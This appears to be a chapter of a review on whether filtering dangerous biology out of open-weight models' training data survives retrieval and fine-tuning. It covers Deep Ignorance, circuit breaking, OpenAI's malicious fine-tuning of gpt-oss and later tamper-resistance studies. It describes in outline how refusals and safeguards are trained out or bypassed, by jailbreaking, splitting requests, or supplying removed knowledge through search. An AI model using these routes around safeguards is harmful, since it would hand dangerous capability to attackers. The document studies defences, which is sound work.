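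The argument also assumes that the model can learn the material from its context. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models cannot perfectly solve every task from a description. A single fact or definition is easier to learn this way than a general skill. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that became better at mathematics in general by training on many worked solutions. If a developer removed that ability, putting a few of the solutions in a prompt would probably not restore all of it. The model also needs enough background to understand what it reads. The tiger sentence works because the model still knows what cats and stripes are, and it might fail on a model whose developer had removed most of zoology.

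Finally, the material has to fit in the context window. A recipe takes a few lines, but the literature of a whole field would not fit at once. A search tool can fetch it in parts, though the user or the model has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together.

Shumailov and colleagues report no experiments to test this claim. They rely on the animal example, earlier research on learning from context, and an illustration of the bomb case. O'Brien and colleagues later tested the claim on models trained on filtered data from the start.

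## The Deep Ignorance experiment: filtered models given the answer in context

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published a test of whether a model that never learned a subject can still use a passage about it. They worked at EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Most of the paper examines how well filtering pretraining data safeguards open-weight models. Some developers, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, had reported filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that none had described their method, how much data they removed or how much difference it made.

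The team therefore trained its own models from scratch, with and without filtering, and kept everything else the same. Differences between the models' scores should then come from the filter, apart from some random variation.

### Building the filtered models

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion were half web text and half more specialised material, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia, and questions and instructions with answers. The team included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do reasonably well on the biology questions of the WMDP benchmark, because otherwise the filter would have had little to remove. One run took about five days on 128 data-centre processors, and the contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

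To build the keyword list, the team had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subjects WMDP covers. It then rechecked each term and kept only those much more typical of these papers than of general biology. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the software flagged any document containing at least two of them.

The strong filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise the subject. The classifier removed 4.96% of the second-stage documents, and the team replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. For the models trained on filtered data, the team repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained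 on the same number of tokens.

In a test that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents that the team had labelled as relevant, but only 44% of the documents it flagged had that label. The team accepted these false positives because it preferred to remove too much rather than too little. It also set the weak filter's classifier to drop any document with a part that had more than about a 1% probability of being relevant.

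O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much laxer filter, which used the classifier in both stages with a threshold of 50%. It removed only 0.94% of first-stage documents and 2.02% of second-stage documents. The model's scores on the biology questions still fell, though by less than with the stricter filters. Much of the relevant knowledge therefore seems to come from a small share of the text.

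Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering, including the work of building the keyword list and the classifier, added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team published its code and models but withheld the documents that the filters had removed.

### Scores without any passage

The team first had to find out what the filtered models still knew. Simple guessing tricks work on many of WMDP's biology questions, so the team made two stricter sets of questions.

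The robust set keeps the multiple-choice format. The team showed three larger models the answer options without the questions, and each model still picked the right answer more than half the time. The team then dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868.

The cloze set has 1,076 questions, and the model never receives the options together. The software instead runs the model on the question q with each possible answer a in turn and computes:

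score(a) = log p(a | q) / |a|

Here p(a | q) is the probability the model assigns to the answer, and |a| is the answer's length. Adjusting for length keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. A model with no relevant knowledge should get about 25% on either set.

To check that the models had not become worse in general, the team tested them on MMLU, which covers academic knowledge, and on PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, which cover everyday reasoning and reading. The scores below come from the page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model. The last two rows show circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen topic. The team used it as a baseline because earlier tests had found it the most resistant to tampering. Latent adversarial training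 is an addition to circuit breaking. The developer disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke the unwanted answers, and trains the model not to give them.

| Model | Biology, robust set | Biology, cloze set | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
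| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

On the cloze set, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On the robust set they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, and circuit breaking did better. Some of the remaining score may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology. The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter had removed examples of the question format. To test this, the team gave the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model extra training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points on the robust set, leaving the gap between them unchanged, so the filtered model probably lacked the knowledge.

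O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak-filter model has a higher average than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, where scores varied a lot between models for reasons that may have little to do with the filter.

The team also tried to draw out the knowledge with prompts, without changing the weights. Filtering did better than circuit breaking against automatically optimised prompts, but worse against prompts that included sample questions with their answers.

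### Fine-tuning the filtered models

Fine-tuning undid the effect of the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. In the main attack, O'Brien's team fine-tuned its models on 24,453 scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Li and colleagues had collected these papers for WMDP and written the benchmark's questions from some of them, so the attack used material unusually well suited to the test. A run took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors.

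All the models improved on the biology questions with fine-tuning, but the filtered ones still finished noticeably below the unfiltered model. The model with circuit breaking matched the unfiltered model after only a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards.

Deep Ignorance also compares its attack with those in ten earlier papers on removing dangerous biology knowledge. The longest earlier attack ran for 3,000 steps, and six ran for 500 or fewer. The comparison is rough because the models, data and settings differed, and because it counts how long each attack ran rather than how long it needed to succeed.

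Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, so the team repeated the test with general Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, even though the text was unrelated to the subject. If a developer relied on circuit breaking alone, a customer who meant no harm could therefore remove the safeguard.

The team also considered an attacker who fine-tunes a model on the documents that the filter had removed. It fine-tuned on 80,000 of the documents that the classifier had rated most relevant and, for comparison, on the same number of tokens from the scientific papers. The papers raised the scores more, so the main test was probably the harder one, although the difference might shrink if the attacker had everything that the filter removed.

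Filtering was not the best defense in every comparison. When O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the models' internal activity instead of changing the weights, the filtered models resisted the attack surprisingly poorly on the multiple-choice questions but held up on the cloze set. They suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking resisted this attack better.

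The team also tried teaching the models false information by having a language model rewrite the papers with wrong facts and mixing the results into the last stage of training. The models learned the real facts slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, but the false papers often raised their scores on the biology questions. The team thinks the texts may have made the models more familiar with biological language, which helps with guessing. It found no convincing evidence that adding false papers worked better than filtering alone.

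O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering resists tampering, and they do not expect it to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited good data. They also admit that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very many, because someone who can run 100 can almost certainly run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble obtaining suitable texts. A person with a search tool avoids that problem, because one relevant page in the model's context may be enough to answer a question.

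### The same questions with and without the abstract

To test this, the team wrote a new set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the WMDP collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, write a question about each. According to O'Brien and colleagues, each question was supposed to meet three conditions:

- It has a single correct answer, which an expert would know without the abstract.
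- Someone who is not an expert would find it hard without the abstract.
- The same person would find it trivial with the abstract.

The instructions to Claude also addressed the weaknesses of WMDP. Each question had to make sense without the paper and could not mention it. Claude had to avoid making the correct answer the longest one, and the instructions fixed in advance which letter would be correct.

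The team then ran each question closed-book, with only the question and the options, and open-book, with the abstract as well. If an abstract had been about Kellmoor pottery, for example, the question might have asked which metal gives the glaze its colour. A model that never learned about Kellmoor would have to guess closed-book, but open-book it could read in the abstract that the metal was copper.

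The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book mode. In the open-book mode they scored much higher, slightly below the unfiltered model. Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this result the year before. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but it had not affected the models' ability to read them in context.

The result also bears on unlearning, although the team made the filtered models without it. These models come close to the ideal of exact unlearning but do not fully match it, because the filters missed some relevant documents and removed many harmless ones. The test therefore supports Shumailov and colleagues' argument that a better unlearning method would not solve the problem.

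Unlike filtered models, the unlearned models that Peng and colleagues tested often failed to use a passage that contained the answer. Those models had undergone training designed to disrupt how they handled the unwanted subject. Filtering involves no such training, so it leaves the model's ability to understand text on the subject largely intact.

It is not clear why the filtered models stayed slightly behind. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best answers may draw on both the weights and the context. The instructions to Claude fit that explanation. They asked for a challenging, PhD-level question that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge as well as the paper, so some questions may not have been answerable from the abstract alone. If so, the unfiltered model had an advantage even with the abstract in context, but the advantage was small.

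For a downloaded model, this means that filtering the pretraining data has little effect on questions that a single fetched page can answer.

### Circuit breaking as a defence against the passage

The team found that circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstract. With it applied, the models failed to answer correctly even when the answer was in their context.

Circuit breaking adds small sets of extra weights at several layers of a finished model and trains them on two kinds of text. Let h(x) stand for the original model's internal activity on a text x, and h′(x) for the activity after the change. The training aims for:

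h′(x) ≈ h(x) for harmless texts

h′(x) · h(x) = 0 for texts on the unwanted subject

The first condition keeps the model's behaviour on other subjects roughly the same. In the second, the activity is a long list of numbers that defines a direction, and a product of zero means the new direction is at right angles to the old one. The aim is to make the model process such texts so differently from before that the information in them is lost.

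Circuit breaking works on retrieved text because the model's layers process a passage from the web the same way as one the user types, and the scrambling depends on the text's subject, not its source. Circuit breaking makes the model unable to use a page in its context, whereas a retrieval filter keeps the page out.

It also means that the safeguard is part of the model file. Somebody who downloads the weights and connects them to an unfiltered search engine still gets the safeguard, and no setting in the search software can switch it off. The other defences against retrieved text discussed so far (retrieval filters, account checks and hardware locks) all depend on something outside the weights. However, none of the models in the study kept the protection once the team had altered the weights.

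When developers release open weights, circuit breaking may stop people who only add a search tool, but not people who are also willing to change the model. The study does not show how many people are in each group.

According to EleutherAI, adding plain circuit breaking to the strong-filter model also lowered its average on the general tests from 55.5% to 52.6%, and its HellaSwag score from 55.9% to 48.0%. Adding latent adversarial training seems to avoid most of this loss, since the strong-filter model averaged 56.6% with both methods. With or without latent adversarial training, the models scored close to chance on the robust biology set when they were not given the abstract, at 25.0% to 27.8%.

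Those averages don't capture the loss for people with good reasons to work on the subject. A vaccine researcher who gives the model a paper on a virus would presumably get little help, because the method works the same way whoever supplies the text. Circuit breaking would also rule out the private databases for trusted users, since these work only if the model can use what a provider puts in its context. A provider who wanted both circuit breaking and private databases would need a separate version of the model without circuit breaking.

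O'Brien and colleagues present filtering and circuit breaking as complementary because filtering protects better against fine-tuning, while only circuit breaking worked when the prompt supplied a passage on the subject. The published open-book comparison covers unfiltered models, filtered models, and filtered models with circuit breaking, but not unfiltered models with circuit breaking. It therefore does not show how well circuit breaking would prevent a model that already knew the subject from using such a passage.

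### Small models and a passage handed over

The models are weak even for their size. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, while two open-weight models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo-2 7B, scored 72.4% and 67.3%. The team stopped training soon after its model passed 50%, to save money for the filtering experiments. Larger models have improved a great deal since, and they are likely to make better use of a supplied passage than these did. They might also work out some of the removed facts from the science that remains in their weights, which would make filtering less effective. O'Brien and colleagues did not test either possibility and leave larger models to future work.

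They are also base models, which have not been fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold a conversation. EleutherAI warns that they often fall into repetition and are not meant for deployment. They can answer multiple-choice questions but cannot act as assistants, so the study could not test how filtering would interact with the refusal training and tool use that a released assistant normally has.

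The open-book result is limited because a model can pick the right one of four options by finding a fact in the abstract it was given. The questions don't test whether it can explain a method, correct a mistake or make a plan, which would matter more to someone trying to cause harm. They are also proxies, so a model might use a passage well to answer them and still be of little help with a real project.

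The fine-tuning results are uncertain for a different reason. O'Brien and colleagues note that tests like theirs can only give a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that other attacks would probably recover more. The results therefore don't guarantee that the filtered models would withstand as much fine-tuning under a different attack.

Filtering also does not work for every kind of unwanted behaviour. The team tested smaller models from another group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text from their pretraining data. These models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered version, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers worked better on them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful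 requests, which do not require exact facts. If they are right, filtering is best at removing exact facts, which a search tool is also best at supplying, since one page may be enough.

Every question came with the one abstract that answered it and no irrelevant or contradictory text, so O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book mode to retrieval that never fails. A real search tool returns a mix of useful and useless pages, and the relevant document may be missing, behind a paywall or many pages long. The model would also have to write a suitable query, and Casper and colleagues think it plausible that a model without knowledge of a subject would write worse queries.

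The team chose each abstract and placed it in the context, so no model in the study searched for anything. The test therefore probably overstates how much a small filtered model could do with a real search engine, though a larger model with more practice at searching might do better than these results suggest. The test also does not measure how much the model adds for a person who, as O'Brien and colleagues remark, could use the search tool directly.

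## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss with a web browser

In August 2025, the month the Deep Ignorance paper came out, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), a study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. OpenAI had filtered some biology out of the model's training data. Before releasing the weights for anyone to download, the team trained a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology while using a web browser, then measured how dangerous it had become.

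Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated misuse by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change.

### What OpenAI took out of the training data

OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from gpt-oss's pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

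Halving a dataset is imprecise because it removes half of the ordinary biology along with half of the dangerous material. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a fact that appeared in a hundred of them would still appear in about fifty, and the model could still learn it. O'Brien's filters chose which documents to remove based on their content.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train the published model much further.

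The team considered that such an attacker might train the model to stop refusing or raise its ability in a dangerous field, and calls both malicious fine-tuning. The team did both with OpenAI's own best methods, to approximate what the most sophisticated attackers could achieve. The model then almost never refused, and it kept its general ability. OpenAI described the procedure only in outline and did not publish the altered weights.

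OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse the web. For this study, it trained the model to browse better because its earlier work had found that browsing substantially improves scores on biology tests. The study is therefore closer to what someone with a downloaded copy could do than the Deep Ignorance test, where the researchers gave the model the right abstract.

OpenAI was worried about the model helping novices, but the attacker in the study is an expert. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the training data, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what a novice could gain. However, a skilled group could do the training once and publish the trained model for novices to download.

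Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should spell out such assumptions before they test an open-weight model, because they cannot withdraw it after release. Zhang proposes a profile with six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description is fairly specific about skill and money but gives no time limit.

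### Results on the biology tests

The team used four internal tests and compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with human experts, three open-weight models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, then OpenAI's leading hosted reasoning model. It used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

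| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an experiment failed, using protocols that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below the experts and o3, above the other open-weight models |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
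| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open-weight models within the margin of error |

The model did best at answering written questions and worst at debugging protocols, where it scored below the experts even after training aimed at that skill. The table also shows that refusal rates can be misleading. The version OpenAI released scored 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question, but the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. Taking the model's most common answer from several attempts did not improve its score on the tacit-knowledge test.

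Zhang puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind o3 on tacit knowledge rather than one point ahead, perhaps because the figure refers to a different version of gpt-oss. Either way, the two models' scores are close.

The team also worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of new biotechnology, on four tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with particular dangerous pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers standard laboratory methods. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical problems in virology, and World-Class Biology (WCB) asks open questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

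Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the extra training, which may explain part of its lead over the other open-weight models. They acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could get from the other models. To estimate how much better tools would help DeepSeek, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product whose makers had implied that it was built on DeepSeek R1. When they compared models without browsing or malicious fine-tuning, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the internal tests.

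### From the scores to the release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. A month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system that can browse the web, as High in biology. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

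OpenAI first confirmed that the unaltered gpt-oss-120b did not reach its indicative thresholds for High in any of the three areas the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It then used the fine-tuned versions to test whether an attacker could raise the model to High in the first two areas. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either.

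For biology, much of the reasoning relies on a comparison with o3. If o3 is below High, and the strongest version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make is less capable than o3 overall, then gpt-oss should be below High too. This inference depends on OpenAI having placed o3 correctly and on the tests capturing the abilities that matter. Wallace and colleagues also gave weight to how little gpt-oss added to existing open-weight models, an argument that OpenAI's critics dispute. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model, but they don't claim to settle its risk level.

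The research nonprofit METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release. It noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA score therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would classify the model as High. METR asked for more checks on that test, and OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and reran all the models.

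METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, in which METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not show them to METR or explain the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close the fine-tuned gpt-oss came to the threshold for High.

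The review was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights, or what could happen if somebody with more resources than the assumed attacker trained the model further. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out could then return to a public model without anyone intending harm.

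### The comparison with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect of the data reduction by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. The two perform about equally on general tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition), but OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology datasets, so the team expected it to do better on biology. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, so that refusals would not distort the comparison, and found that the two models' biology scores were similar.

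One reading is that OpenAI's reduction was too weak. It left half the biology data in several datasets, which may be enough for a model to learn most of the subject. Casper and colleagues describe the result as one ineffective implementation of filtering. They compare it with studies in which filtering clearly reduced biology knowledge, and suggest that success may depend on details of the method, which model cards often omit. The Deep Ignorance results fit this reading, since even O'Brien's laxest filter, which removed very few documents, lowered the biology scores.

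The other possible explanation is that this kind of filtering does little for a model as capable as gpt-oss. O'Brien's models were much smaller, and a large model may need fewer examples to learn a fact. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models require more extensive filtering. Also, the WMDP questions mostly test factual knowledge, while several of OpenAI's tests require the model to diagnose a failed experiment, which may depend more on general reasoning than on any particular document.

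The evidence doesn't settle which interpretation is right, but the first seems better supported for the halving. The comparison with o4-mini provides little evidence about the effect of the hazard filter. Wallace and colleagues say that o4-mini missed the halving, but do not say whether its data had gone through the same filter. If it had, both models would have lacked the same dangerous documents, and their similar scores would not show the effect of removing them.

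OpenAI also trained the models separately, so they differ in more than their data, and gpt-oss might have had some other advantage in biology that hid a loss from the halving.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that if cutting the biology data made no visible difference, an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they note as a limitation that restoring the documents removed by the hazard filter, which they did not try, might have raised the model's abilities further. The fine-tuned model therefore may not have been the worst case.

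### The comparison that is missing

The study was not designed to measure what removal achieves when a model can search. That would take four scores. Let s(U, search) be the score of an unfiltered model with a browser, s(F, search) the score of an otherwise identical filtered model with the same browser, and s(U, none) and s(F, none) their scores without it. The effects of filtering are then:

without search: s(U, none) − s(F, none)

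with search: s(U, search) − s(F, search)

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models with and without a supplied abstract, and found a much smaller gap between the models when the abstract was supplied. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with and without browsing, but it had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison, and o4-mini is a poor substitute. The published scores fit equally well whether the browser makes up for everything the filter removed or an unfiltered gpt-oss with a browser would have scored well above the one OpenAI tested.

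Wallace and colleagues say that most of the improvement in biology came from the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. That suggests search is useful to an attacker, but not that it replaced filtered knowledge, because a browser also supplies facts that no model of this size would remember, even if trained on unfiltered data.

The design of the tests also limits what a browser can do. On ProtocolQA, the team blocked sites such as protocols.io, where models could have looked up the correct protocols. The experts who wrote TroubleshootingBench used protocols from their own laboratory work that nobody could find online. Both choices are sensible, since otherwise the tests would partly measure copying. But they exclude the easiest case for search, where the answer is on a public page, like the Kellmoor recipe. The blocking on ProtocolQA was in effect a small retrieval filter, which a person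 at home would have no reason to run.

Browsing mattered much less in cybersecurity. The team trained another copy of gpt-oss to solve hacking puzzles, again with a browser. According to an automated classifier, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for practical reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too early on a good approach. It scored no better than o3 on any of the cybersecurity tests. A search tool seems to help most when a model fails because it lacks a fact.

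### Open-weight models on the same tests in 2026

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now old. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and its own new model, Beam, on the four SecureBio tests without tools.

Three of the tests, HPCT, MBCT and VCT, give the model a question with four to ten statements and ask it to select the true ones. It scores only if its selection is exactly right:

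accuracy = (number of questions where the selected set equals the correct set) / (number of questions)

Guessing scores poorly under this rule because even four statements allow 15 possible selections of one or more, compared with four possible answers on a WMDP question. WCB requires written answers, which three language models grade against a rubric.

The last column of the table gives the scores that SecureBio measured in April 2026 for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, a leading hosted model at the time.

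| Test | Human reference | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5, pre-release |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| MBCT | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| VCT | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2), text questions only | 52.0%, including questions with images |
| WCB | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

On HPCT, the lowest-scoring of the 13 open-weight models got 48.3%, well above the human reference. The human figures are rough, because the experts on HPCT and MBCT answered only questions matched to their own fields. Reflection AI and SecureBio ran their tests separately, so a gap of a few points between the last two columns means little. The two VCT scores also come from different sets of questions.

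SecureBio has also changed some of the tests. WCB had 70 questions when OpenAI used it and has 96 now, so the scores from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. Still, many current open-weight models score about as well as leading hosted ones on these tests. A lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1-0528 in mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence of how much an open-weight release adds now.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could raise the capabilities of open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. They therefore advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds beyond that of models already available.

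Reflection AI based its own decision mainly on that second comparison, and rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" relative to other open-weight models. The company describes filtering Beam's pretraining data for personal information and sexual content, and says that future filtering will target individual harms. So Beam, the open-weight model with the highest HPCT score, seems to have had no biology filter like the one OpenAI used.

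Reflection AI also tested how often the models refused high-risk biology requests from a set written by SecureBio. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while the other models refused at most 35.9%. These differences matter much less against the attacker OpenAI imagined than they do when people use the models unmodified, because Wallace's team trained the refusals out of gpt-oss without harming its general ability.

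High scores on these tests do not show that a model can help a beginner do anything in a laboratory. Reflection AI recruited 20 people with no scientific training, gave ten of them a pre-release version of Beam and ten Kimi K3, and allowed them five hours to write a plan to recreate a historical pandemic virus, with no laboratory work. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one participant who scored 56 accounted for most of the difference. The company concludes that neither model gave novices material help, although the group was too small for a firm estimate. Participants could use only their assigned model, so the trial does not show what a beginner could do with both an open-weight model and a search engine.

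## What restoring removed knowledge costs, and what search does not supply

Someone who wants an open-weight model to use knowledge that its developer removed can fine-tune the model on texts about the subject, or leave the weights unchanged and supply the texts through a search tool. Removal increases the amount of fine-tuning needed, and several studies since Deep Ignorance have measured by how much. Removal may also leave gaps that search does not fill, because the model still has to write good queries and judge the results, but there is much less evidence about this.

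### How researchers measure recovery

O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the same fine-tuning and compared the scores. Most later studies instead count how much fine-tuning a model needs to catch up with one that trained on everything. They compare the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

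The researchers measure tamper resistance by counting how many tokens it takes to fine-tune a model on the removed subject until its loss on new texts about that subject is as low as the unfiltered model's. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

The studies of language models removed knowledge of harmless subjects as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, too few for useful tests of dangerous abilities.

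### Confining knowledge to a part that the developer deletes

Training-data filters make mistakes, so some documents on an unwanted subject get through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to confine what a model learns about the subject to a small set of weights that the developer can delete after training.

In each of the model's processing blocks, the team reserved the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which do the block's computation. Training on texts labelled as the unwanted subject changed only the reserved weights. For some of the texts labelled as other subjects, the team switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining texts trained the whole model as usual. After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

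They tried this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. After the removal, the model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well needed 92 million. When the team used the unlearning method RMU instead, 13 million tokens were enough. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so undoing the localization took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model's training data contained.

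Localization did about as well as a strict filter against fine-tuning. Its advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. In a separate test on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, the team left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The model learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. Localization made the Wikipedia model's training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

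Shilov and colleagues expect the method to have the same weakness as filtering when someone supplies the removed knowledge in the context.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or drops a whole page, even if only one sentence is about the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not, and used the labels in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In token removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads the original.

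Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

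Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and again compared them with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model. The model with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model with token removal 13 times as many.

The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began. So a model can seem to have very little knowledge before tampering and still be easy to restore. Larger models also recovered after fine-tuning on a smaller share of their pretraining tokens, and this share fell fastest with size for RMU.

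### Training against the subject during pretraining

Filtering pretraining data only withholds text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression. They first removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the documents their classifier had ranked the most medical of all, which changes the weights so that the model predicts those documents worse.

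The table shows how many PubMed tokens, in millions, each model needed before its loss matched the unfiltered model's. The RMU column is for a model that had document filtering before RMU.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering and RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
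| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest models, restoring the removed knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with every increase in model size. DETER did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, but much less to their general knowledge.

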